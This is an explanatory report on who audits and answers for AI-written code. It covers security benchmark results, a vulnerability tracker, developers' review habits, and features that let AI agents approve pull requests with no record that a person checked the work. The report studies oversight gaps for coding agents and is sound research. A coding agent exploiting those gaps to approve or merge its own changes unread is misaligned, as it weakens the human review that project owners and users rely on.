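# Auditing AI-generated code: who could check it, and who would answer for its failures

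## What does auditing code mean, and what is missing for AI-written code?

In a software audit, someone other than the author checks a program, or the process used to produce it, against criteria stated in advance and reports a finding that others can rely on. Most software is never audited and usually gets lighter checks instead. Developers test their own work, and a colleague reads each change before release.

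Those safeguards suit code that people write inside organisations, at a pace that other people can read. Coding agents are AI systems that plan and carry out programming work themselves by editing files, running commands and submitting changes. With these agents, a single developer with no company behind them can publish far more code than anyone will read. Some developers practise vibe coding, which means they describe the software they want and accept the result without looking closely. AI-written code means any code whose text came mainly from an AI system, whoever asked for it or approved it. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (De La Cruz, 2026) draws on public talks, essays and research papers to argue that plausible code is becoming easier to produce while verification and accountable human judgement matter more. This is a good statement of the problem, although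 it rests on an interpretation of how prominent people describe the field, not on measurements.

### How a change reaches users

A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores every file and its past versions. An author, either a person or a coding agent, changes the code on a branch, a parallel line of versions that leaves the main one untouched. The author then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change, which means adding it to the main code. According to *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting site GitHub, proposing a change instead of merging it directly lets collaborators discuss it and comment on specific lines before a problem reaches the main branch. Automatic checks usually run at this stage. If the reviewers are satisfied, someone with the authority to do so merges the change. The project later publishes a release, or the operator of a website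 puts the new version into service.

Members of a company team usually all have write access to one repository, and they use pull requests to start discussion of a change. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, use and alter, also take changes from strangers. A stranger edits a separate copy of the code and sends a pull request from there. GitHub describes this approach as popular because newcomers can begin without coordinating with anyone first. A maintainer then decides whether the project accepts the change.

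*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) divides this path more finely for work done by coding agents, into nine events: someone assigns a task, the agent produces a plan that a person may approve, the agent writes the change, a pull request opens, automatic checks run, a reviewer comments, someone approves, someone merges, and the new version goes into service. Not every project goes through all of them. GitHub requires another person to approve a change before merge only if someone has configured that rule. A developer who owns the repository and works alone can go from an instruction to a public release without a second person taking part.

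Many releases are libraries, collections of functions that other programs call. A company that builds a product on a library uses the library's code, and often its later updates, without seeing any of the pull requests behind them.

### An invented case: the clinic's records

A freelance developer asks a coding agent to add a function to an open-source library that will take a record number and return the record. Nobody commissioned the work or paid for it. The agent writes the function and some tests, then opens a pull request in the freelancer's name. The tests pass. The library's maintainer, a volunteer, skims the change, merges it and includes it in the next release.

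A software company uses the library in a booking product and includes the new release in the version it sells to a clinic. Neither the function nor the company's own code checks whether the person requesting a record has permission to see it. A patient who changes the number in a web address gets another patient's record, and someone soon copies thousands of records.

### Tests, reviews and audits

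Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outcome with the expected one. The comparison needs an oracle, the testers' term for a person or mechanism that decides whether the program behaved correctly. *Software Testing*, a chapter of the IEEE Computer Society's guide to the software engineering body of knowledge (SWEBOK), repeats Edsger Dijkstra's warning that tests can reveal bugs but cannot prove that none remain, since nobody can test a realistic program completely. In the clinic case, the agent's tests requested an existing record and confirmed that the right one came back. A test that signed in as one patient and requested another's record would have exposed the flaw, but somebody would have had to think of that requirement first.

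Who runs a test depends on its purpose. The author of code typically tests it in isolation. End users run or help run acceptance tests, which check whether the finished product meets their needs. Tests of legal compliance usually happen because an outside regulator requires them.

Code review adds a second reader, usually a colleague or a maintainer. According to Microsoft's *Collaborate with pull requests*, a training page for developers, finding bugs is mainly the job of tests, and a good review catches less obvious problems. Reviewers generally work within the project and decide for themselves what is good enough. SWEBOK's *Software Quality*, from an earlier edition of the guide, describes a more formal review called an inspection, in which a trained moderator leads two to five checkers in comparing a sample of the work with a written set of rules. The author always takes part. The group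 accepts the work, accepts it on condition that corrections are verified, or decides to inspect it again. A volunteer maintainer with a queue of pull requests rarely has enough people to run an inspection.

An auditor has a narrower task than a reviewer, which is to check whether code, or the process that produced it, conforms to a particular rule. SWEBOK defines the purpose of a software audit as independently evaluating conformance to regulations, standards, guidelines, plans and procedures. Participants have set roles, and the audited organisation sends a representative. The team must correct each nonconformance identified in the audit report.

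The narrowness matters in the clinic case. Under the rule "every function that returns personal data must confirm the caller's permission", an auditor can fail the lookup function, and a stranger can repeat the check. Without a stated rule, the verdict is less clear, because many libraries deliberately leave permission checks to the programs that call them. The freelancer could argue that the company should have added the check, and the company could argue that it expected the library to have one.

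Auditors also differ in how independent they are of the organisation they examine. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces a definition from ISO, the international standards body, under which auditors must not be responsible for the thing they examine. In a first-party audit an organisation examines itself, or has someone do so on its behalf, and in a second-party audit a customer examines a supplier. ISO's draft auditing guidance (2025) concentrates on these two and refers to a separate standard for third-party certification, which is carried out by an outsider to both sides. For software testing, SWEBOK describes a third party as an independent facility, usually an accredited one, with no link to the product's development.

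The company that sold the booking product could have audited itself (a first-party audit), the clinic could have audited the company, and an accredited laboratory could have audited the product for anyone interested. The freelancer, working alone, could not have done even a first-party audit, because the auditor must be someone who is not responsible for the code. No independence requirement applied to the pull request, but SWEBOK notes that industry guidance can require some independence in software quality work for avionics, railways, nuclear power and medical devices. For critical systems, that can mean keeping the checkers free from technical, managerial and financial pressure.

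A procedure for auditing code does not ensure that an audit takes place. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, published standard 1028 for software reviews and audits. According to IEEE's summary, the standard covers how to carry out five types of review and audit, but not how to decide when one is necessary or what to do with the results. IEEE has since made the standard inactive because it went ten years without a revision. These omissions do little harm inside a company, where managers can order an audit and act on the report, but outside a company someone else needs the power to do both.

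### The missing forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum. The forum may question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office.

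Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, whether or not anyone imposes them, because without it the actor is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" so as to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries can secure redress but cannot punish anyone. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. A code auditor could likewise work without powers of its own, as long as customers, courts or software distribution sites acted on its findings.

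Openness does not meet this definition. Bovens regards transparency as a prerequisite but not enough on its own, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. The open-source lookup function, for example, was public from the day the pull request opened, and anyone could have noticed the missing check. But no particular person was required to look at the code or entitled to an explanation from the freelancer.

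A manager can ask an employed programmer why the check is missing and dismiss them for leaving it out. A paying customer can demand a repair or withhold money, and in some industries an inspector can require documents and impose a fine. Each of these is a forum in Bovens's sense. The freelancer did this work without an employer, a client or a supervising regulator. The maintainer came closest to being a forum, because they could question the change and refuse it, and Bovens counts a veto among the possible consequences. But his concept is mainly about answering for conduct after the fact, and after the merge the maintainer could do little more than reject the freelancer's next contribution. If the freelancer had owned the library, there would have been no separate maintainer to question the change.

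The company is easier to hold to account because the clinic is its customer, and authorities that supervise the handling of patient data may also take an interest. The clinic and the authorities can question the company, but nothing short of a lawsuit obliges the freelancer to explain anything to a firm they have never dealt with.

A conscientious freelancer would make the flaw less likely but would not close this gap. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue, a good quality in a person or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. In an earlier handbook chapter, Bovens allowed that the forum might be one's own conscience. Many careful volunteers may see themselves as answering to their conscience, but that gives the clinic nobody to question.

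Farrag and Saber conclude that coding agents did not create the accountability gap. Volunteers published unaudited libraries long before agents existed, and an approval on a pull request never recorded what the approver had understood. But more code now arrives this way, some of it with serious flaws, and its authors are less able to explain it. A coding agent can generate a fluent justification of the lookup function but cannot face consequences. The freelancer can, but someone who never read the function can account only for what they asked for and what they checked. For AI-written code, auditing only the finished text therefore misses much of the conduct a person could answer for.

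Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four coding tools with eighteen policy documents from seven providers. The terms commonly make the user, in our case the freelancer, responsible for evaluating what the tool produces, but Farrag and Saber found no documented record that would show whether the user had done so. They studied only published documents, so their findings cannot show how carefully developers check. The documents also contain no forum in Bovens's sense. The terms divide responsibility between the provider and the user, and the clinic's patients are neither.

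### Who audits, what they verify, and who answers

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Johan Olsen, who describes accountability as the work of establishing facts and assigning responsibility, setting and applying standards, and building the capability to sanction. For AI-written code, this work divides into three problems, and solving one does not solve the others.

Someone has to do the auditing, but no organisation had the task of examining the clinic's library or a reason to pick it out from the many others that changed that week. An auditing body would need the competence to judge the code and access to the freelancer's process as well as the published text. It would also need to be paid by someone other than the freelancer, or be protected from the influence that comes with the freelancer's payment.

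That body would then need a way to verify that the developer had applied the relevant principles. An auditor could write a test for "refuse a record to any caller who lacks permission for it", but "handle patient data responsibly" is too vague to check. Other principles concern the process, for instance that a person reads every change before merge. An auditor cannot confirm this from the finished code and would need a record made at the time, as well as a reason to trust that record.

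Even a flawless audit report does not fix the code or compensate anyone, so responsibility for the failure is a separate question. The freelancer requested the function, the maintainer merged it, the company sold it, the clinic chose the product, and a provider supplied the agent that wrote the code. Law and contract give some of them duties, but each can point to a check that another left out. An auditor who had examined and passed the function would be one more party who might be responsible.

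## How much AI-written code is there, and how often does it fail?

Any count of AI-written code is incomplete, because some tools leave no mark on the code they produce. Two figures from 2026, one for companies and one for public repositories, give a rough idea of the scale.

In organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, AI writes roughly half of all committed code, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). (A commit is a set of changes saved to a repository.) Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, does not explain how it arrived at this figure, which could count lines or commits and could come from customers' repositories or a survey. Its press release for the report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), omits the restriction to organisations that use the tools, which makes the claim much broader without any extra evidence.

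Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at Georgia Tech, said early in 2026 that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had made over 4% of the previous month's public commits on GitHub, and that the share was still climbing. Zhao gave the figure in an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* but didn't describe how the commits were counted. A count is at least possible, because Claude Code normally signs its commits. The share for all AI tools together must be higher, but the share of commits doesn't measure the share of code, since one commit can change a single line or add thousands.

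The two figures are compatible because one covers every tool inside firms that chose to use them, and the other covers one tool across everything public on GitHub. Neither measures how much of the code a person read before release, which matters more for auditing.

### Laboratory tests

Veracode has run the same kind of test on successive models since July 2025. The method appears in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four kinds of flaw:

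- SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into an input field
- cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants a script in a web page that other people open
- log injection, where an attacker writes false entries into a program's log
- weak cryptography, where the code relies on an encryption method that experts no longer trust

In each task, a model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do. The function could be written safely or unsafely and still work, and the prompt does not mention security. Veracode then checks the code with its own static analysis tool, which looks for known kinds of flaw without running the code. The model passes if the tool finds none.

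In July 2026 the average pass rate was 56%, almost the same as a year earlier, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68%. In October the average rose to 62%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a post on a personal blog, checked the October results against the breakdown by kind of flaw and could not make them agree. The earlier editions have the same problem:

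| Pass rate (%) | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86 | 87 | 87.4 |
| SQL injection | 82 | 83 | 83.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Log injection | 13 | 12 | 12.6 |
| Simple average of the four | 49 | 49.3 | 50.4 |
| Veracode's overall average | 55 | 56 | 62 |

If each kind of flaw has 20 tasks, the last two rows should match, but they were six or seven points apart until July and nearly twelve apart in October. Unequal weights could explain the difference, but as Vonk notes, Veracode has not published any weights. Veracode also tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the rise may come from adding stronger models. The results for the four kinds of flaw alone show an improvement of about one point since July.

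The 73% record is also a smaller improvement than Veracode (2026) reported. The report gave the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. On an 80-task test, a difference of one percentage point is less than one task.

The difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is more informative than the average. Avoiding SQL injection or weak cryptography mostly means choosing a standard safe pattern, which models usually do. To prevent log injection, whoever writes the code has to trace user input through the program to wherever it ends up. Veracode acknowledged in its first report that people also find this analysis hard to do consistently. It gives no results for human programmers on the same tasks, so the 12% pass rate does not show that a person would have done better.

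A failed task also doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code, because the tool checks one function on its own, and the rest of a real program might clean the input before it reaches that function. A pass proves little as well, because none of the four kinds of flaw is a missing permission check. The clinic's lookup function could have passed every one of these tests.

Veracode checks that the code's syntax is valid but not that the code does its job. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study by Ilya Kabanov that tested both function and security. Kabanov gave 200 tasks to four models that were current in mid-2026. They solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was meant to expose. Checkmarx, which sells code security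 tools, paid for the study and said it had no influence on the design or the conclusions.

Both Veracode and Kabanov tested models, but many developers use agents, which can run their code and revise it. In November 2026, Endor Labs, another security vendor, tested a complete agent with one of the strongest models then available (*Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*). The agent did about as well on security as it had with the previous version of the model. Endor Labs also threw out 63 solutions because the model had reproduced published fixes from its training data, so results on older public flaws can overstate a model's ability. Still, this is the most recent test cited here, and it gives no sign that a better model in a working agent has solved the security problem.

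### Flaws with a worked-out attack value

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, tried to show that flaws in AI-written code are real and not just suspicious-looking. They gave each of seven models 500 prompts for security-sensitive functions and analysed the resulting 3,500 programs with Cobalt, a tool from the company they founded. Cobalt flagged 55.8% of the programs. When it could translate a suspicious line into a formula, it then used a solver called Z3 to search for values that make the formula true.

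The main example is a line of C that reserves memory for a list of *n* whole numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the program requests 4 × *n* bytes. If the machine stores sizes in 32 bits, any result of 2³² or more wraps around past zero, like a car's mileage counter. Z3 finds an *n* that causes this, for instance *n* = 2³⁰ + 1. The program then needs 2³² + 4 bytes but reserves only 4, and writes about a billion numbers into memory it hasn't reserved. A single check on the size of *n* would prevent this, but none of the seven models consistently included one.

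Z3 produced a value like this for 1,055 findings. The rest rely on patterns in the text, as an ordinary scanner's would. The solver proves only that the arithmetic can fail under the stated conditions, so Blain and Noiseux overstate the result when they call the 1,055 findings proven exploitable. The solver can choose *n*, but an attacker would need some way to supply it to a real program. The example also assumes 32-bit sizes. On a 64-bit machine, the same *n* would lead to a request for about four gigabytes, with no wrap-around.

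Running the code gives better evidence. Blain and Noiseux picked seven findings, wrote small attack programs for them and triggered the fault in six. One attack extracted every record from a test database, including an invented credit card number. In the seventh case, a protection built into Python blocked the attack. Because the sample was small and hand-picked, we can't use it to estimate what share of the 1,055 findings could also be triggered.

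The 55.8% average also depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Models failed 87% of the prompts about integer arithmetic and 25% of those about cryptography, and each category had 100 prompts. No human programmers wrote the same functions for comparison. Most of the models were older or cheaper, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Blain and Noiseux expected stronger models to behave similarly but did not test them.

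*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that expectation. Surikov had four Claude models write Python for 26 security-related prompts, ten times for each of two configurations, and scanned the results with two standard tools. Opus 4.8, the strongest of the four, produced a clean first draft 54% of the time, and Haiku 4.5 did so 31% of the time. Studies of small models therefore probably overstate how often large ones fail. But newer models were not always safer, since Sonnet 5 was clean 35% of the time and the older Sonnet 4.6 was clean 47% of the time. Surikov gives no human baseline, and the results again come from scanners rather than working attacks.

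General requests for secure code help only a little. In a smaller experiment with 50 prompts and five models, Blain and Noiseux added instructions to follow good security practice, and the share of flawed programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. More specific instructions seem to work much better. Surikov cites an experiment by Kharma and colleagues in which prompts that told the model how to avoid the particular weakness cut vulnerabilities by 94.5%. But the person writing such a prompt has to know which weakness to expect, and a developer who is vibe coding often will not.

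### Published code and the human baseline

Rates are much lower in published code. Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 files that credited an AI tool in their text, all from public GitHub repositories. Surikov reports that they found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of files. Surikov's wording doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all the files or only of those in Python, the language with the highest rates.

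The 12% figure is compatible with laboratory failure rates near 50%. Researchers choose laboratory tasks because each one offers a chance to make a particular mistake, while many files in a real project never touch a database or a password. People may also have corrected the code before publishing it. The 12% figure is probably more relevant to an auditor who wants to know how many files in a repository need attention, but the laboratory rates are more relevant to one checking a function that handles patient records. Schreiber and Tippe's files came from repositories as they stood by 2025, so older models wrote them. Also, a weakness that a tool can detect in a file may still be impossible to exploit.

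We can't tell from these studies whether people would have written safer code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared human-written and AI-written code directly. They collected human-written functions from more than 34,000 open-source repositories, then had AI models write new functions using only the docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers attach to functions. They ran the same analysis tools on both functions in each of the 787,562 resulting pairs, which were in Python, Java and C.

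In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security findings than the human code, and more severe ones. In C, the human code had more high-severity findings for memory errors. This is the clearest evidence here that AI-written code can be safer than human code, although Blain and Noiseux found some of their worst results in C. These findings can both be true because a model can fail at a task most of the time and still do no worse than the programmers it learned from. Blain and Noiseux observe that most C code on the internet lacks the size check their models left out.

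The comparison in C also has limits. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, which leaves less room for memory errors and may mean that they do less. The human functions were developed in working projects and had to handle cases that a short description omits. The models were older ones from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and the findings came from scanners; nobody tried to exploit the reported flaws. Improta and colleagues later ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of their tasks, selected as especially prone to problems, and got security findings on about a third.

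In a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, summarised by Blain and Noiseux, participants with an AI assistant introduced significantly more vulnerabilities than those without one and were more confident in their code. Assistants have improved a great deal since then, but their users may still be overconfident. This matters for code review because people who trust a change have less reason to read it closely.

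On this evidence, AI-written code is less safe than human code in some common languages, but in C it is safer in at least one respect. A single failure rate for all AI-written code would hide this difference between languages.

### Tracing known vulnerabilities back to an AI tool

*Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by the Georgia Tech security lab SSLab, starts from vulnerabilities already found in released software and listed in public databases such as the CVE catalogue. Each entry may link to the commit that fixed the flaw, and the tracker works backwards from that commit.

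The system compares the code before and after the repair to find the lines at fault. It then uses git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced them. Next it checks that commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author credit or a bot's email address. If it finds one, a language model analyzes the repair to identify the vulnerability, then assesses whether the commit caused it or only changed the same file. The system counts only the cases that pass this last step.

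Tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it is easiest when the repair changes a faulty line. In the clinic case, the repair would add a permission check that had never existed, so only the surrounding lines could be traced, and someone may have edited those since for other reasons. The lab acknowledges that git blame sometimes points to the wrong commit and that the language model can be wrong about a case.

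The lab found about 18 cases in 2025, starting in May, according to Georgia Tech's news article *Bad Vibes*. It then found 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. These add up to 74, the total that The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* gives as of 20 March, so the March figure evidently covers only part of the month. The latest total on the tracker's site is 78 cases as of 24 March 2026, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

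Developers were using agents more, so the rise does not show that AI-written code was getting worse. Claude Code, which accounts for the most cases, also adds a signature to its code, which makes those cases easier to identify. The lab cannot calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how much AI-written code was in use.

Zhao, who founded the project, describes the count as a lower bound. The method requires a published fix, and only 24% of the 46,831 advisories the lab had scanned came with one. It doesn't cover closed-source software or flaws that never received a public entry. It also misses commits without an AI signature, either because the tool leaves none, as with GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, or because the developers removed it. Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project that relies heavily on vibe coding. It has more than 300 security advisories, but the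 lab could confirm only about 20 as AI-linked because the developers had removed most of the traces.

Zhao used projects like this to make an informed guess in Infosecurity Magazine that the true number was five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases across open-source software. The lower bound of 78 is not completely firm, since some of those cases could be mistakes, and a signature shows that an agent took part in a commit, not that it wrote the faulty line. But the missed cases very probably outnumber any false alarms.

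The 74 cases are fewer than 0.2% of the 43,849 advisories scanned by then, but the true share of vulnerabilities caused by AI could be higher. Zhao told The Register that the remaining advisories were not necessarily the result of human-written code, because the lab had only been unable to detect AI involvement in them. The tracker therefore has no human baseline. The models behind its cases are also at least several months old, since a flaw has to be written, released, discovered and repaired before it can appear in the tracker.

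The tracker, however, offers stronger evidence of exploitability than the scanner studies, because it lists flaws in released software that someone reported and a project repaired. A public entry does not mean that anyone used the flaw in an attack. Several recent cases also resemble the clinic's. OpenClaw checked a message sender's display name against a list of permitted users, so an attacker could get in by choosing a matching name. A program called MyTube let people who had not signed in make themselves administrators. Tests built around injection and cryptography would not cover either mistake.

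### How long would the reading take?

A reviewer can catch a missing permission check by reading the code and thinking about who should be allowed to call it, but the quantity of code makes this difficult. In interviews by Lyu and colleagues, cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026), one developer reported committing a few hundred lines a week before using coding agents and 10,000 to 20,000 afterwards.

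Suppose that a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour, or one line every nine seconds. A week's work of 300 lines would once have taken 45 minutes to read. The new output would take 25 to 50 hours. The reading speed is an assumption made for this calculation, not a measurement, but a large error in it would not change the conclusion:

| Reading speed | 10,000 lines | 20,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
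| 200 lines an hour | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| 400 lines an hour | 25 hours | 50 hours |
| 800 lines an hour | 12.5 hours | 25 hours |

A colleague who did nothing else in a 40-hour week would have to read 250 to 500 lines an hour to keep up with this one developer. A volunteer maintainer with one free evening a week would fall behind at any of these speeds.

This is one person's account and probably not typical. Some of those lines may be in tests or configuration files that need less attention, and a reviewer can reasonably skim repetitive code. But the calculation leaves out time for discussing a problem or reading the corrected version. Another developer in the same interviews said pull requests were piling up because agents produced changes faster than people could review them.

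The author may not be much help to the reviewer either. Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage disappeared when participants had to extend the program without an agent.

Reading speed doesn't matter for some developers. Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman with no formal software training who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, covering scheduling, payroll and support for note-taking. The platform went into real use. She could open a page and judge whether it worked as she intended, but she could not directly see whether a backup was usable.

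## Who checks AI-written code today, and what record does the check leave?

Whoever asks a coding agent for a change is usually the first person to check it, and many developers never bring in a second. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and asked how they review the code:

| How developers check an agent's code | Share of respondents |
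|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect the diff (the list of added and removed lines) | 56% |
| Try to understand the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests or checks | 38% |
| Rely on another developer | 21% |
| Rely on another AI tool | 12% |

Most respondents (69%) agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents produce. More than half had trouble reviewing large changes, and about as many found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

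Wu and colleagues recruited these developers in August and September 2026, first through social media posts and referrals and then through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They received 583 submissions and discarded most of them, including 251 that were completed too quickly to be credible. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining respondents lived in the United States, and about a third answered as freelance or independent developers. The sample doesn't represent developers in general, and the answers are self-reported. About half the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. The real share is probably lower, because people tend to describe their habits generously.

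Reading the code is also only part of supervising an agent. While it works, an agent may ask permission to run a command, read a file of passwords or change the settings of a live system, and the finished code may show no trace of this. Wu and colleagues asked respondents about seven types of action. Among the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. For six of the seven types, the 65 respondents whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed approved actions without close review more often than the rest.

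Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Some tools log each session even if the user doesn't, so records may be more common than that. But an auditor who arrives months later may well find little beyond the code itself.

### Companies with required reviewers

In a company, the second person to read the code is normally a colleague, and the site that hosts the code can require that colleague's approval before a change is merged. On GitHub, an administrator turns this requirement on for a branch. The administrator can also require that the approval come from someone other than the last person to edit the change, or have GitHub cancel an approval when new commits arrive, so that code added after the review needs a new approval. Farrag and Saber note that, by default, administrators can bypass these rules.

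Agents make it less obvious who counts as a second person. A developer who approved a change that an agent had made on their instructions would in effect be reviewing their own work. GitHub prevents this for its Copilot cloud agent, since neither the agent nor the developer who assigned the task can give the required approval. Other tools handle the step before a merge differently, according to the documentation that Farrag and Saber collected in August 2026:

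| Tool | What comes before a merge |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, so a person has to |
| Devin, from the company Cognition | Cognition recommends review by a person but also offers automatic merging |
| Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents | An agent can approve pull requests below a risk level that the user sets |
| Claude Code | Anthropic advises review; in "auto mode", a second model blocks the merge of an unapproved pull request until a person overrides the block |

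With Cursor's PR Routing & Approval, a team writes its approval criteria once and sets the highest risk level that an agent may approve. When a pull request arrives, the agent rates its risk using the team's policy files and any findings from AI reviewers. It approves the change only if the rating is within the team's limit and no AI reviewer has reported something that needs a person. To keep a pull request from passing by rewriting the approval policy, the agent applies the old policy or, if it can't, leaves the decision to a person.

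Cursor tells its users that the product does not replace a full code review, but a low-risk change can now be approved without a person reading it.

GitHub followed on 1 September, when it announced that administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that count towards the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The function is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. When it announced the approval function, GitHub did not say whether Copilot may approve a change that this agent wrote.

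For about a decade, bots have merged some code changes, mostly library updates, without a human reading them. These older bots apply a fixed rule, such as "accept minor updates that pass the tests", and do not judge a change's content. Farrag and Saber argue that the new element is software that assesses a particular change and then gives it the same kind of approval a person would.

How much this loses depends on how good the human reviewers were. Several studies from before coding agents, summarised by Farrag and Saber, suggest that reviewers spend most of their effort on something other than bugs. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft in 2013 and found that 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to the code. In 2015, Czerwonka and colleagues reported that around 15% of comments concerned possible defects, while at least 50% concerned how easy the code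 would be to maintain. At Google in 2018, Sadowski and colleagues found that over 80% of changes went through at most one round of comments, and that developers committed 70% of changes within a day of sending them out for review.

These figures are shares of comments, so they don't show what share of bugs reviewers catch. A reviewer who makes seven comments, one of them about a serious flaw, may have caught the only serious flaw in the code. McIntosh and colleagues came closer to measuring what review achieves. In three open-source projects, they found more defects after release in components whose changes had drawn little participation from reviewers. Those components may differ in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that more review would have helped. Still, it is a reason to think human review does some good, though an approval alone is weak evidence that the code is safe.

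### What an approval records

An approval shows only that someone with the right to approve did so. Farrag and Saber looked for a record that the user had actually checked the code. They collected 121 items (107 after removing duplicates) covering the four tools in the table, GitHub's own controls and the providers' policies. For each tool, they went through the nine workflow events, from assigning a task to putting the new version into service. At each event, they noted who may act, who acted and under what name, who has to check, and what record remains. They also noted whom each provider's terms make responsible for the output.

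Farrag and Saber looked at nine events in each of four tools and found no record of the check in any of the 36 places one could appear. For example, GitHub by default doesn't run automated workflows on a pull request from Copilot's agent until a person with write access clicks a button. GitHub advises reading the code first, but the click leaves the same record whether or not the person read it.

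Of the 18 mechanisms that Farrag and Saber examined, 15 hold work back until a check takes place, but users or administrators can turn off or bypass 13 of those. For nine of the 15, the vendors do not state whether the control is on by default.

An auditor could usually find out who approved a change on GitHub, because the page for each pull request shows this, but could not tell whether that person had read the code. Farrag and Saber go too far when they conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from the published record who had endorsed the change. They base this on the audit log that GitHub gives organisations of activity in their accounts. The log has a single type of entry for a submitted review, whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented on it, and GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days. But GitHub has to store the difference somewhere, because its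 required-approvals rule counts only approvals.

Even the name on an approval can mislead, so an auditor counting approvals by people could include some by software. Automations in Cursor run under the account of the person who configured them until the team moves them to a shared account. GitHub's log has a field for marking AI agents, but Farrag and Saber found nothing to confirm that it would identify the shared account as an agent.

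To test their classification, Farrag and Saber had a second coder label the mechanisms without seeing the first coder's labels. The two coders agreed on 12 of 13 decisions about whether a mechanism forces a check, and on 11 of 12 about whether a person performs it. Some agreement would happen by luck, so Farrag and Saber report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

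Observed agreement on the 13 decisions is 12/13, or 0.923. The reported kappa of 0.81 implies a chance agreement of about 0.604, since (0.923 − 0.604) / (1 − 0.604) ≈ 0.81. Kappa for the other 12 decisions is 0.75. Both scores are fairly high on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, but they are imprecise because there are so few decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.44 to 1 for the 13 decisions and 0.28 to 1 for the other 12.

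Both disagreements concerned the rule that Copilot's agent cannot approve its own pull request. The second coder could not find the quoted rule in the archive because the saved web address had returned an error. The first coder then checked the archive and corrected it.

Kappa measures agreement about the mechanisms, not about the missing record. A better guide to whether the record is really missing is how often Farrag and Saber's other claims of absence were correct. The first version of the study made eight claims that a vendor had documented nothing on some point, and five were wrong. Saber, who joined the project after the initial coding, found four of the errors by reading each vendor's pages in full, and a later audit found the fifth. One of the five errors was the omission of Claude Code's block on unapproved merges, which happened because the first coder had overlooked the page that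 describes it. Of the three remaining claims, one needed a qualification.

The claim that no record of the user's check exists is probably right for these four tools as of August 2026, though a company may well keep better records of its own. It was not one of the eight claims, but it is the same kind of claim, and Farrag and Saber invite readers to weigh it against the error rate of five in eight. Its own chance of being wrong isn't necessarily the same, because Saber found no counterexample in a full reading of the vendors' pages, which also covered most of the material behind this claim.

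Farrag and Saber cite Peralta and colleagues, who manually inspected 717 pull requests from coding agents. Of the merged requests, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. A third of the rejected requests had no recorded reason for rejection. An auditor would have no way of knowing whether a reviewer who wrote nothing had read the change closely.

### Open-source projects with volunteer maintainers

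In an open-source project, the maintainers check contributions, and usually nobody can force them to. An unread pull request stays in the queue unless a maintainer merges it without reading it.

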